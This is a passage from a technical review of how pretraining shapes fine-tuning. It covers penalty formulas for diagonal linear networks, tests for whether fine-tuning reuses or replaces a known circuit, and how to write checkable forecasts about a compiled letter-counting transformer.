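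The coefficient β is the product of two weights, a hidden weight and an output weight. (Strictly, it is the difference between two such products, so that it can be positive or negative.) This is what lets pretraining influence fine-tuning. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so a feature with larger weights learns faster. After pretraining from tiny starting weights, a feature with coefficient b has a hidden weight of √|b|, and an unused feature has a hidden weight of about zero. Lippl and Lindsey then reset all the output weights to a small value γ. The initial learning speed of each feature is proportional to the sum of its squared weights:

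s = |b| + γ²

The quantity s acts as the feature's head start, and also determines the outcome. If there are fewer fine-tuning examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Training in very small steps until the error is zero picks the one with the smallest total penalty, where each feature contributes:

s · q(2β/s), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

If β is small compared with s, the penalty is close to β²/s. It is then high for large coefficients on weak features and low when the answer is spread over several strong features. If β is large compared with s, the penalty is close to 2|β| · (ln(2|β|/s) − 1). This grows almost in proportion to |β|, so spreading the answer does little to reduce the penalty, and the network tends to rely on a few features.

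A network with two features, A and B, shows the possible outcomes. Suppose that γ is 0.1, so an unused feature has s = 0.01, and that there is one fine-tuning example, for which the right answer is 1. The formula then gives these coefficients:

| What pretraining left | s for A and B | Inputs for A and B | Fine-tuned coefficients | Share of the answer from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A used, B unused | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 99% |
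| A used, B unused | 1 and 0.01 | 0.05 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.99 | 1% |
| Both used | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.81 and 0.38 | 81% |
| Both used, then weakened | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 90% |

In the first row, the two features predict the answer equally well, and training reuses A. Relying on A alone would cost 0.9, and relying on B alone would cost 8.6.

The second row changes only the input for A, which is now a weak clue. A alone could still fit the example, but only with a coefficient of 20 and a penalty of about 110, so the network learns B instead. Whether it reuses the old feature therefore depends on both the data and pretraining. An exception in the data can also rule out any solution that relies on A, as would happen if the first row had a second example in which A is 1, B is 0 and the answer is 0. Exceptions to the planted pattern in the counting experiments had a similar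 effect.

The last two rows show how the network uses two features from pretraining, A and B. With s = 1, it spreads the answer over both, while with s = 0.1 it relies more heavily on A, which is more informative. It still favours pretrained features over new ones, since an unused feature as informative as A would get only a tenth of A's coefficient. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, meaning that the network is biased both towards features from pretraining and towards using only a few of them.

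They proved that the preferences for old features and for sparsity trade off exactly. Suppose that raising β by 1% raises a feature's penalty by ℓ%. If γ is zero, raising the pretrained coefficient by 1% then changes the penalty by (1 − ℓ)%, because doubling both coefficients doubles the penalty. For β = 1, ℓ is 1.89 when the pretrained coefficient is 1 and 1.43 when it is 0.1. When ℓ is near 2, the pull towards old features is strong and the pull towards sparsity is weak, and when ℓ is near 1, the reverse is true. Nested selection occurs at values in between.

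Lippl and Lindsey tested the theory on networks with 1,000 inputs, 40 of which mattered in pretraining. When the new task used only a few of those 40, fine-tuning benefited little from the smaller number of relevant inputs unless they first shrank the pretrained weights, as the formula predicts. When the new task used some of the 40 and some other inputs, the fine-tuned networks did better than both networks trained from scratch and pretrained networks in which they retrained only the output weights.

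These are among the few real predictions in this literature. Lippl and Lindsey say they derived them from the penalties before running the simulations, except that they had already seen nested selection in ReLU networks before deriving the penalty for those networks. The predictions concern how test error should vary between conditions and don't include probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts of a mechanism. They still show that a theory of fine-tuning can be used to make predictions before the results are known.

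The match is weaker beyond these networks. For ReLU networks, the theory assumes that training minimises the change in the weights, an assumption that Lippl and Lindsey treat as a useful approximation. On image classifiers, shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved a convolutional network, but shrinking or enlarging a vision transformer's weights made it worse. The theory doesn't predict how much rescaling will suit a given architecture.

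### The same function with different weights

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to other starting weights and found that two networks can compute the same function after pretraining but fine-tune differently.

The cause is the balance between the layers before pretraining. Anguita and colleagues describe it with a number λ between −1 and 1, which is negative if the first layer's starting weights are smaller than the second's. If all the starting weights are tiny, an old feature's head start is proportional to (1 + λ)|b|, apart from the contribution of the reset output weights. Setting λ to −0.9 cuts it to a tenth of its value at λ = 0. The last two rows of the table show the same change, which moves the network towards nested selection. At λ = −1 the head start disappears, and fine-tuning proceeds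 as it would without pretraining.

They distinguish four regimes by whether the outcome depends on pretraining and whether fine-tuning keeps learning features or mostly reweights fixed ones. Which regime gives the lowest error depends on how many features the two tasks share and how many new ones the second task needs. Outside the solvable model, the balance between layers also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in transformers that learned modular arithmetic.

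In a diagonal linear network, forecasters could predict each coefficient after fine-tuning from b, γ, λ and the training examples. The formula gives the exact answer, so the task is a good check that a forecaster understands the setup. A harder version would withhold λ and the hidden weights and give only the pretrained function. An honest forecaster would then have to spread probability over several outcomes. A ReLU network with planted features is a more realistic test, since the features are still known but the formula is only a guide.

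### Reusing a unit or activating an idle one

The idle neurons in the addition networks raise the question of when fine-tuning uses spare capacity. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) studies this question in a network small enough to track every unit. A student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network with fixed random weights. In the main experiment, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. The student learns from one teacher and then from another, with a separate set of output weights for each.

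The overlap V between the teachers' hidden weights sets how similar the two tasks are, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. For very large inputs, a set of equations describes the average course of training. After the first task, one of the student's two units closely matches the first teacher and the other is idle.

What happens next depends on V. If the teachers are identical, the trained unit moves briefly and returns to its place, while the idle unit stays largely idle (reuse). If they are unrelated, the idle unit learns the second task and the trained unit hardly moves, so the old circuit survives beside a new one (a bypass). In between, the trained unit partly matches the new teacher. Training turns it towards the new task while the idle unit makes up the difference, and the student forgets more of the first task than at either extreme. Lee and colleagues found evidence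 for the same account in networks trained on mixtures of two image datasets.

A forecaster who assumed that forgetting increases steadily as tasks become less similar would do badly here. Cases of intermediate similarity are also hard to label, because the model's answers depend on both an altered old unit and a newly active one. An evaluator using this testbed should either allow a "mixed" outcome or ask for a number, such as the share of the second task's output that comes from the trained unit. The evaluator could also ask how far the trained unit's weights will have turned by a given step, which has a clear answer.

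The account assumes that the first task leaves some units idle. The concentrated addition network meets this condition and the distributed one does not, which fits their different speeds on subtraction. The right value of V for those networks is less clear. Addition and subtraction use the same frequencies, which suggests a high overlap, yet the concentrated network still relied heavily on its idle neurons. Lee and colleagues could set V before training because they had built both teachers. For ordinary tasks, a forecaster would have to estimate V from the pretrained weights without knowing which solution to the second task the network will learn.

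## Deciding after training whether the circuit was reused or replaced

In Lee and colleagues' student network, which has only two hidden units, researchers can see which unit performs the task after fine-tuning. In a transformer they have to infer this from tests, any of which can mislead. Evaluators should therefore write down the whole labelling procedure before the first fine-tuning run, because someone who chooses among the tests afterwards can usually find one that supports the forecast.

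### The possible outcomes

The evaluator starts with the variable the old circuit computed, which in the counter is the number of a's. The evaluator then checks whether the fine-tuned model still computes this variable and whether the model's answers on the new task depend on it.

If the model still computes the variable and its answers depend on it, the model has reused its circuit. The simplest case is a wrapper, where the model still counts a and then adds one. If the model still computes the variable but its answers don't depend on it, fine-tuning has built a bypass. If the model no longer computes the variable and its answers come from a new circuit, fine-tuning has overwritten the old one. Bypass and overwriting are both forms of replacement.

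The redirected counter fits neither question well. It no longer counts *a*, so the old variable is gone, but its answers still depend on the same head and MLPs, so this is also reuse. The evaluator should still label it separately, as re-aiming, because a forecaster who predicted a wrapper would have been wrong.

Some models will use both the old circuit and a new one. For these models, the evaluator should record the share of the answer that comes from the old circuit.

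### A rule fixed in advance

Before training, the evaluator writes down:

- the components of the old circuit and the exact activations to patch
- the programs that the fine-tuned model might run, such as "count a and add one" and "count b"
- pairs of test strings on which these programs disagree
- the control models, and the random sets of components to compare with the circuit
- a threshold for each test, and the label to use if the tests conflict

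For the counter, the evaluator could patch the old circuit's activation from one string into the run on another and compare the new answer with each program's prediction. If at least 80% of the answers match "count a and add one", the label is wrapper. If at least 80% match "count b" and the old components do the counting, the label is re-aiming. If at least 80% don't change, and ablating the old components does no more damage than ablating random ones, the label is replacement, and the evaluator uses a probe for the old count to distinguish bypass from overwriting. Any other result is mixed or undetermined. The 80% threshold is only an example, and running the same patches on the pretrained model, where the evaluator knows the right result, would give a better one.

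A rule set in advance can fail because of its controls. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the user writes, for example, "I think the answer is B". They compared two models before and after the final stage of training. In six middle layers, they replaced each version's attention patterns with those the other version produced on the same prompt. This moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Their rule required the swap to move behaviour more than twice as far as the strongest random control. One model failed this test because some of the random sets of layers included one with an important head, and swapping those sets moved behaviour 63% to 74% of the way.

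They then ran new controls that excluded this layer, and all 20 random sets per model stayed below 30%, which counted as no effect under their rules. The second comparison is more informative, but they designed it after seeing the results of the first. An evaluator who starts from a known circuit can exclude its components from the random sets at the start.

### Patching the old count on abaa

The compiled counter's head outputs 1/(1 + w) when it selects w letters, so it outputs 1/4 on abaa. After fine-tuning to count b, the wrapper answers 4 and a model that counts b answers 1.

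To find out how a model got its answer, the evaluator runs it on aabb, saves the head's output at the last position, and inserts that output into the run on abaa. Since aabb has two a's and two b's, the head outputs 1/3 whichever letter it counts. With the wrapper, the model converts this to 2, adds one and answers 3. With the re-aimed circuit, it answers 2. If a different circuit produces the answer, the answer stays at 1.

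| What fine-tuning did | Answer on abaa | After patching the head from aabb | After replacing the head's output with its average | Can a probe read the number of a's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 4 | 3 | Same answer for every string | Yes |
| Re-aiming | 1 | 2 | Same answer for every string | No |
| Bypass | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Overwriting | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Ablation gives the same result for the wrapper and the re-aimed circuit, and patching gives the same result for bypass and overwriting, so the evaluator needs several tests to tell the four apart. The last row applies only if the new circuit doesn't use the old head. If the new circuit has repurposed the head, patching will disturb the answer in ways that neither program predicts, and the evaluator will have to work out what the head now does.

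The second string has to break the planted pattern. The string abbc follows it, with one a and two b's, so the wrapper and the re-aimed circuit would both output 2.

### Ablating the old components

If the model's answers fail without the old components, it needs something those components supply, but the failure may be general damage. Li and Subramani tested circuits at several points in the pretraining of a language model with about a billion parameters. Late in training, on one multiple-choice task, removing the top 30% of components cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing a random set of the same size cut it to 38–63%. When they removed only 10% of components, a random set did as much damage as the circuit.

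A small testbed, such as a compiled counter with two heads, may have too few components to compare ablating the circuit with ablating randomly chosen components. The evaluator can instead check whether the damage from ablating the circuit is specific to one task. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), removing the heads behind one task reversed the model's choice in 84.3% of cases on that task and in 0.8% on a matched recall task. In a grammar-trained model, ablating the counting circuit should ruin counting but leave the model able to report the letter 40 places from the end.

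Ablation can also miss a model's dependence on a component, because other components may compensate for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which the rest of the network made up about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. An evaluator would then see only about 30% of the true effect and might wrongly conclude that the model bypasses the component.

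### Patching the old variable

Patching is more specific than ablation because it changes one variable and leaves the component running. A positive result shows that the answer depends on whatever differs at that point in the network between the two strings. It does not test features that the strings share.

Patching in different directions can identify different components. Suppose a network refuses a request if either of two components detects a problem. Copying a "no problem" activation into one of them during a harmful request won't stop the refusal, so neither component looks necessary. Copying a "problem" activation into either one during a harmless request triggers the refusal. If refusal instead requires both components to detect a problem, only the first kind of patch finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the first direction as a test of what is necessary for a behaviour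 and the second as a test of what is sufficient to produce it. The patching test on the refusal-tuned copying networks in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* used the second direction, so it shows which parts can trigger a refusal but not which parts are necessary for one.

It is easy to read too much into a patch late in the network. In both the wrapper and the re-aimed counter, copying the second MLP's output from aabb gives the model's usual answer to aabb, because that output already includes the effect of every earlier step. The patch shows that the answer passes through the MLP, but not what the head counts.

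A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason by activating parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduces the term "hidden pathways" for these. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four pretrained language models. Each planted unit fires only when its input exceeds the highest value it reaches on the benchmark prompts, so ordinary runs are unaffected. The researchers can switch the unit off to see whether a patch relied on it.

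Methods that search for the best direction to patch were especially vulnerable to planted pathways. On a pronoun task, three of the four kinds of planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. Two common checks for unusual patched activations did worse than chance at spotting successes that relied on the planted pathways.

Liu and Chen's check limits later units to the range of values they take in ordinary runs and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units, so the problem may be uncommon. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task with one type of restricted search.

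*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier example from Makelov and colleagues in which patching a single direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's entire output didn't reduce it at all.

If fine-tuning bypasses a circuit, the unused circuit remains in the weights, and a patch can reactivate it. The safest patch copies a component's entire output between two ordinary runs of the fine-tuned model, at a location the evaluator chose before training. Copying activations from the pretrained model is riskier because they may fall outside the range the fine-tuned model normally produces.

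### Probing, pruning and reverse fine-tuning

A probe can read the number of a's whether the model has a bypass or a wrapper. It can even recover that number from a model that counts only b's. If all the probe's training strings have one more b than a, it can learn to subtract one from the number of b's. The evaluator should use strings without this fixed difference and train the same probe on a control model that never learned to count a's.

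A probe can also miss a variable that the model represents. The counter's head outputs 1/(1 + w), so a straight-line fit would predict the count badly, while a classifier with one class per count could recover it exactly. Running the probe on the pretrained model first would reveal this problem.

If pruning a few neurons brings back the old answers, the result fits a wrapper but can also fit a bypass, because cutting off the new circuit may let the old one's answer through. Pruning is also a form of training, since the evaluator chooses neurons by how much their removal helps on the old task. Deleting well-chosen weights can teach a language model new tasks, so pruning might create the ability the evaluator is looking for. A fair test would prune the same number of neurons from a control model in the same way and measure both models on new strings.

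If the old ability returns quickly in reverse fine-tuning, the model kept something useful for relearning it. To rule out general skill with the strings and the answer format, the evaluator needs a control that can count b but has never counted a, as in the counting experiments. Even with this control, a counter redirected from a to b could recover quickly by swapping two entries in its lookup table, although it had stopped counting a. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because a compiled model's near-hard attention leaves little gradient for training.

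Jain and colleagues used several tools in every experiment because each tool has known weaknesses. But probing, pruning and reverse fine-tuning all test whether the old ability survives. Even if their results agree, the evaluator still needs ablation or patching to find out whether the new answers depend on that ability.

### Strings on which the mechanisms disagree

Strings without the planted pattern can expose the shortcut, but the evaluator has to choose ones on which the candidate mechanisms give different answers. An answer of 4 on abaa fits the wrapper, but a model that reports the string's length would also answer 4. On acba, the wrapper answers 3, a model that reports length answers 4, and one that counts b answers 1.

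The evaluator should check, over many strings, whether the model's wrong answers are the ones the shortcut predicts. The strings should vary in length and letter frequency, because a model may use the shortcut on some inputs and count properly on others.

### When attention moves to the new letter

If the head in the fine-tuned counter attends to b instead of a, fine-tuning may have re-aimed it, but the attention map alone is weak evidence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested heads in 12 combinations of task and model, and some of the heads had the right attention pattern but did not support the task.

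A stronger test swaps the attention patterns between the two models, as Gupta, Zhang and Jin did. If the re-aimed counter runs on abaa with the original model's attention, its head outputs 1/4 and it should answer 3. The original counter with the re-aimed model's attention should answer 1. If both predictions hold, the models differ in where the head looks, and the counting steps after it are the same. The swap would change nothing in a pure wrapper, because its attention is the same as the original model's.

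To find which weights moved the attention, the evaluator can copy the original weights back one component at a time. In the three-line counter, restoring the head's weights would leave the answer at 1, because the altered lookup table in the first MLP still feeds the head. Restoring the first MLP would return the answer to 3. In the version that stores the choice of letter in the head, restoring the head would return it to 3.

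Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran a similar test on their language models. Copying the pretrained weights of the key heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it gave in to hints. They point out that a copied head still gets its inputs from the rest of the fine-tuned model, so the result rules out only those heads' weights as the source of the difference. They also checked that copying weights could change behaviour, by copying early layers from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one.

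### The same algorithm elsewhere, or two circuits at once

Fine-tuning could also move the algorithm to different components. For example, the model might still count a and add one, but do the counting in a different head. Patching the old head then has no effect. This is replacement, even though the algorithm is the same, because a circuit is a set of components. An evaluator who wants to record the move can patch the other heads and MLPs in turn, using a list fixed before training. The control run on the old task helps show whether the circuit would have moved anyway.

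A circuit discovery method is a poor way to tell whether the algorithm has moved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying how common the input words were. The circuits looked different, but each generally worked on the others' inputs, and repeated runs on the same kind of input also found different circuits. The researchers then trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the researchers' tests detected the difference. Keeping all of a chosen component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. To test for reuse, the evaluator should therefore keep only the old circuit's own connections in the fine-tuned model and check whether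 it still counts b.

Reuse is harder to detect when the old circuit shares the work with a new one. Suppose the old circuit, now re-aimed at b, adds 4 points to the score of the count it computes, and a new circuit adds 6 points to the score of its own count. On abaa, the answer 1 gets all 10 points. Patching the old circuit from aabb moves its 4 points to the answer 2, but 1 still wins with 6. Ablating either circuit also leaves the answer correct. An evaluator who looked only at answers would call this a bypass, although the old circuit supplies 40% of the score. The rule should therefore be based on scores as well as answers. Scores also help identify a backup circuit, which adds little until the main one fails.

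### Other definitions of the same mechanism

The tests so far define reuse by causal dependence on particular components. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) instead calls two models mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes of the input. It treats each input as the product of separate attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A model is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute doesn't raise the model's loss.

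To apply this to the counters, the evaluator could replace some b's with c's and check whether the answer changes. This test uses answers instead of the loss because the right answer differs between the tasks. The answer stays the same for the original counter and the wrapper but changes for both a re-aimed circuit and a newly built one, so this definition groups the last two together. The test shows which letter a model counts, but not whether the old components do the counting.

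Lubana and colleagues also relate mechanisms to the geometry of the weights. They mix the weights of two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, as (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t from 0 to 1. The networks are linearly connected if the mixture's loss never exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. The researchers argue that two networks must have different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected even after the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's. Linearly connected networks may or may not share a mechanism. A curved low-loss path isn't evidence of a shared mechanism either, because the researchers easily found such paths between image classifiers that relied on different cues.

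The test needs two networks that both do well on the same data, so it can't compare the original a-counter with the fine-tuned b-counter. An evaluator could instead use strings with the planted pattern to compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model known to add one. A rise in loss on the path between their weights would be evidence that the fine-tuned model does something other than add one.

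Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two models' algorithms without writing them down. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm the same. They then test whether each model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 if the comparisons split evenly and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

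A test of the congruity score used six hand-written RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 trained variants of each. Congruity was high between models of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the numbers, but 0.01 between those and the two that count duplicates.

This definition works for an algorithm that has moved to other neurons, since the representations need to match only up to a linear transformation. Detecting re-aiming, however, would require comparing the original model on abaa with the fine-tuned one on babb, where the letters are exchanged. The formula can also give different algorithms a score of 1. If one model's variants are nearly identical and the other's differ widely, the two comparisons can come out in opposite directions and cancel. Making the variants requires knowing which components lie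 outside the circuit. The evaluator knows this before fine-tuning but has to establish it again afterwards.

Causal dependence is the most direct definition for a forecast about reuse, because the forecast is about particular components. The other two definitions can add detail to the label, such as which letter the model counts or whether its algorithm has moved.

### When several circuits explain one network

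Every definition that refers to "the" circuit faces the objection that a network may contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they tested just two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings of these algorithms onto the neurons passed every swap test.

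The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each completed the task perfectly with everything else set to zero. The researchers conclude that language models normally spread a task over many partly redundant circuits, and that backups that become active after damage can't explain this result.

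In their own experiments, removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Each circuit can do the task in isolation, but this doesn't show that the full model uses them as two independent routes. The search also optimises which connections to keep, so, like pruning, it may partly create the circuits it finds.

Starting from a known circuit partly resolves the objection. The evaluator doesn't have to choose among 85 candidates, because the compiler or the training procedure specified the components before anyone ran a test. Whether the new answers depend on those components is then a well-defined question, even if other circuits would describe the model equally well. In a compiled model, the idle components also contain only zeros before fine-tuning, so they can't contain an alternative circuit.

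Chen, Jin and colleagues object that benchmarks based on Tracr and similar models assume a single correct circuit. The objection is fair for tests that mark a discovery method wrong for finding a different but valid circuit. It is weaker when the evaluator only checks whether the model's answers still depend on a particular circuit.

Even when the original circuit is known, more than one algorithm can fit the fine-tuned model's outputs. On strings made only of a's and b's, counting the a's gives the same result as subtracting the number of b's from the length. The evaluator can tell which method the compiled counter uses by reading its weights, but needs strings with a third letter to tell which one the fine-tuned model uses.

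It also does not identify the new circuit. If fine-tuning builds one, several subnetworks may fit it equally well, and a forecast that named one of them could be marked wrong arbitrarily. The label "replacement" should therefore require only that the answers no longer depend on the old circuit. Méloux and colleagues note that people who want explanations mainly for prediction and control may not need a unique one. A forecaster can likewise predict the result of an intervention, for example that patching the old head from aabb into abaa will change the answer from 1 to 2.

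## Writing the forecast before training

Once the evaluator has fixed how to label each outcome, a forecaster can commit to a prediction. The prediction has to be specific enough that someone else could run the experiment and check it. Most published claims about fine-tuning are not that specific.

### What a testable forecast contains

A forecast should include:

- the exact starting weights, including any noise that the researchers add
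- the fine-tuning data, including how many strings have the planted pattern
- the optimiser, the learning rate as an absolute number, and the number of steps
- every possible outcome under the labelling rule, with probabilities that add up to 1
- everything the forecaster saw before committing

The forecast's possible outcomes have to include "not learned". When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 10⁻³ on strings without the pattern, it barely learned the task, so there was hardly any new mechanism to label. If the evaluator drops such runs, the forecaster's score will depend on which runs the evaluator kept.

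Each probability should refer to a single run with a random seed that the forecaster hasn't seen. Otherwise, a forecast of 60% for reuse could mean that six runs in ten will reuse the circuit, or that the forecaster is 60% sure every run will.

A forecaster who has read Jain and colleagues' results already knows what happened in the conditions they tested, and a language model may have been trained on those results. Forecasters also gain an advantage from seeing the weights, running the pretrained model or trying a short fine-tuning run, so the evaluator should compare only forecasters who had the same access.

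### Repairing a forecast for the counter

Almost any result would fit this forecast:

> Fine-tuning the counter to count b will mostly reuse its existing mechanism, especially at low learning rates.

A vague forecast could be about the compiled counter or a grammar-trained one. "Mostly" might mean most runs, most components or most of the answer's score. The forecaster could claim success if the model adds one to its count of a, redirects its circuit to b, or does some of each. Replacement at 10⁻² wouldn't refute the forecast, because the forecaster could say that 10⁻² wasn't low.

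The repaired forecast below is for the compiled counter when 85% of the fine-tuning strings have the planted pattern. At a learning rate of 10⁻², Jain and colleagues' model learned to count b when 80% of the strings had the pattern but mostly failed when 90% did, so the result at 85% is hard to guess. Its probabilities are only illustrative.

> The model is the three-line a-counter, compiled for nine letters and strings of up to 40 letters, with random noise added on a scale of 0.001. We will train it to count b, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 10⁻² for 10,000 steps. In 85% of the training strings, there is exactly one more b than a. The label at step 10,000 has a 40% chance of being re-aiming, 20% wrapper, 3% bypass, 2% overwriting, 30% mixed or undetermined, and 5% not learned. There is a 45% chance that copying the head's output from aabb into the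 run on abaa changes the answer from 1 to 2. Before writing this forecast, we had seen the program, the compiled weights and the published results at 80% and 90%, but had done no trial runs.

The forecast needs a separate threshold for "not learned". A pure wrapper would get 85% of strings like these right, so a cut-off of 80% would separate it from a model that had failed. The prediction about the intervention is useful because the evaluator can check it even if people disagree about the label.

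### What simple forecasters would predict

An evaluator can use a person's forecast or any rule that turns the starting information into a prediction. A sophisticated method should have to beat the crude ones. The table shows roughly what five kinds of rule imply for the compiled counter.

| Forecaster | What it needs | Every string has the pattern | No string is made to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
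| Always reuse | Nothing | Reuse | Reuse |
| Pretrained accuracy on the new task | A test set | Replacement | Replacement |
| Relevance rule | The old algorithm and the data | Wrapper | No wrapper |
| Theoretical penalty | The strength of each pretrained feature | Wrapper or a mixture | Counting b directly |
| Internal measurement | The weights, sometimes a trial run | Probably a wrapper | Depends on the measurement |

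"Always reuse" is a strong baseline for compiled models because they have little room for a new circuit. But it doesn't distinguish a wrapper from re-aiming, so a forecaster who uses it has to split the probability between them.

The accuracy rule predicts that a model will reuse its existing ability if it can already do the new task, and otherwise build something new. The compiled counter is rarely right about b before fine-tuning, so the rule predicts replacement even when adding one to its count would fit every string. The rule also wrongly predicts reuse for the grammar-trained models that could already count b but lost the ability when every string had the pattern.

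The relevance rule predicts a wrapper when the old ability plus a simple extra step would be right on every fine-tuning string. It gets both of those cases right, but it's too strict when there are a few exceptions. When 90% of the strings have the pattern, it predicts no wrapper, although the compiled counter seems to have relied heavily on the shortcut.

The penalty formula from the diagonal linear networks gives a less obvious answer, which depends on whether the network already uses a constant. Suppose the inputs are the count of a, the count of b and a constant 1, and the network has so far used only the count of a. If every string has the pattern, the formula (with γ = 0.1) gives a network that takes about 60% of its answer from b and 40% from "a plus one", since it has used neither b nor the constant before. If the network already uses the constant, the share from b falls to about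 3%. A transformer isn't a diagonal linear network, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that a forecaster should ask whether the model already has the parts of the wrapper, as well as the old count.

An internal measurement can be any property measured in the pretrained model, such as how concentrated the circuit is. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the concentrated networks still learned faster when the researchers fine-tuned at a third or three times the learning rate, and when they trained on subtraction before moving to addition. Concentration is therefore a promising predictor of speed, but a forecaster would still have to show that it predicts reuse. The two published methods closest to a usable forecaster both use internal measurements.

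### How easily the model picks up each feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to predict whether a fine-tuned model would rely on a shortcut. In their set-up, a target feature always gives the right label, and a spurious feature usually appears alongside it in the fine-tuning data. In the counting task, the target feature would be the count of b, and the spurious feature would be "the count of a plus one".

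They proposed that the outcome depends on the evidence against the shortcut, measured as the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target, and on how much more easily the model can extract one feature than the other. For the counter, the equivalent examples are strings that break the planted pattern.

They measured extractability with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the label of every example to someone who has only the inputs and a classifier. A label takes 1 bit if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probability is 0.99. The researchers train the classifier on a small block of examples, count the bits needed for the next block, then retrain on everything so far and repeat. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low total. Their predictor is the spurious feature's MDL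 divided by the target's, so a high ratio means that the target is relatively easy to extract.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy, and the network ignored the shortcut completely once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's MDL was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

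The MDL for that target was 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, about twice what plain guessing would give, because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks. An MDL this high shows that a feature is hard to learn, but the exact number means little.

For natural language, they generated English sentences from templates and trained models to judge whether each was grammatical. In one dataset, the real rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. They tested 20 such pairs of features, each with 2,000 initial training examples. For each pair, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model's F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, exceeded 0.99.

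Models needed fewer contradicting examples when the target was more extractable. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. It was −0.58 for a recurrent network built on pretrained word vectors, but that network could learn the target on its own for only 11 of the 20 pairs. The pretrained models tended to learn the target when it was the easier feature, even if the data contained no evidence against the shortcut.

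This last result seems to conflict with the counting experiments, where even models that could already count b took the shortcut. Perhaps those models could extract "a plus one" even more easily than the count of b. Nobody has measured the ratio for them, so they are an obvious test case for the method.

The classifier used to measure extractability starts from the pretrained model with no weights frozen, so the measurement requires fine-tuning the model several times on data that separate the two features. The forecaster has to declare these as trial runs.

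The correlation also depends on the measure. When Lovering and colleagues replaced MDL with the area under the validation loss curve, a closely related quantity, the correlation for T5 strengthened to −0.81, while BERT's weakened to −0.64 and the recurrent network's almost disappeared. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) warns that ordinary probing can give paradoxical or counter-intuitive results. A forecaster should therefore name the measure, the classifier and the size of each block in advance.

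Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes which features the model uses. Their correlations also come from runs they had already completed. To forecast with this method, someone could fit the relationship on 15 of the pairs, then predict the threshold for the other five.

Even then, the forecast would be about features, and a feature doesn't identify a circuit. In the counter, the forecast could distinguish the wrapper, which relies on the count of a, from models that count b, but it couldn't distinguish a re-aimed circuit from a new one, because both count b.

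### The same idea with reinforcement learning

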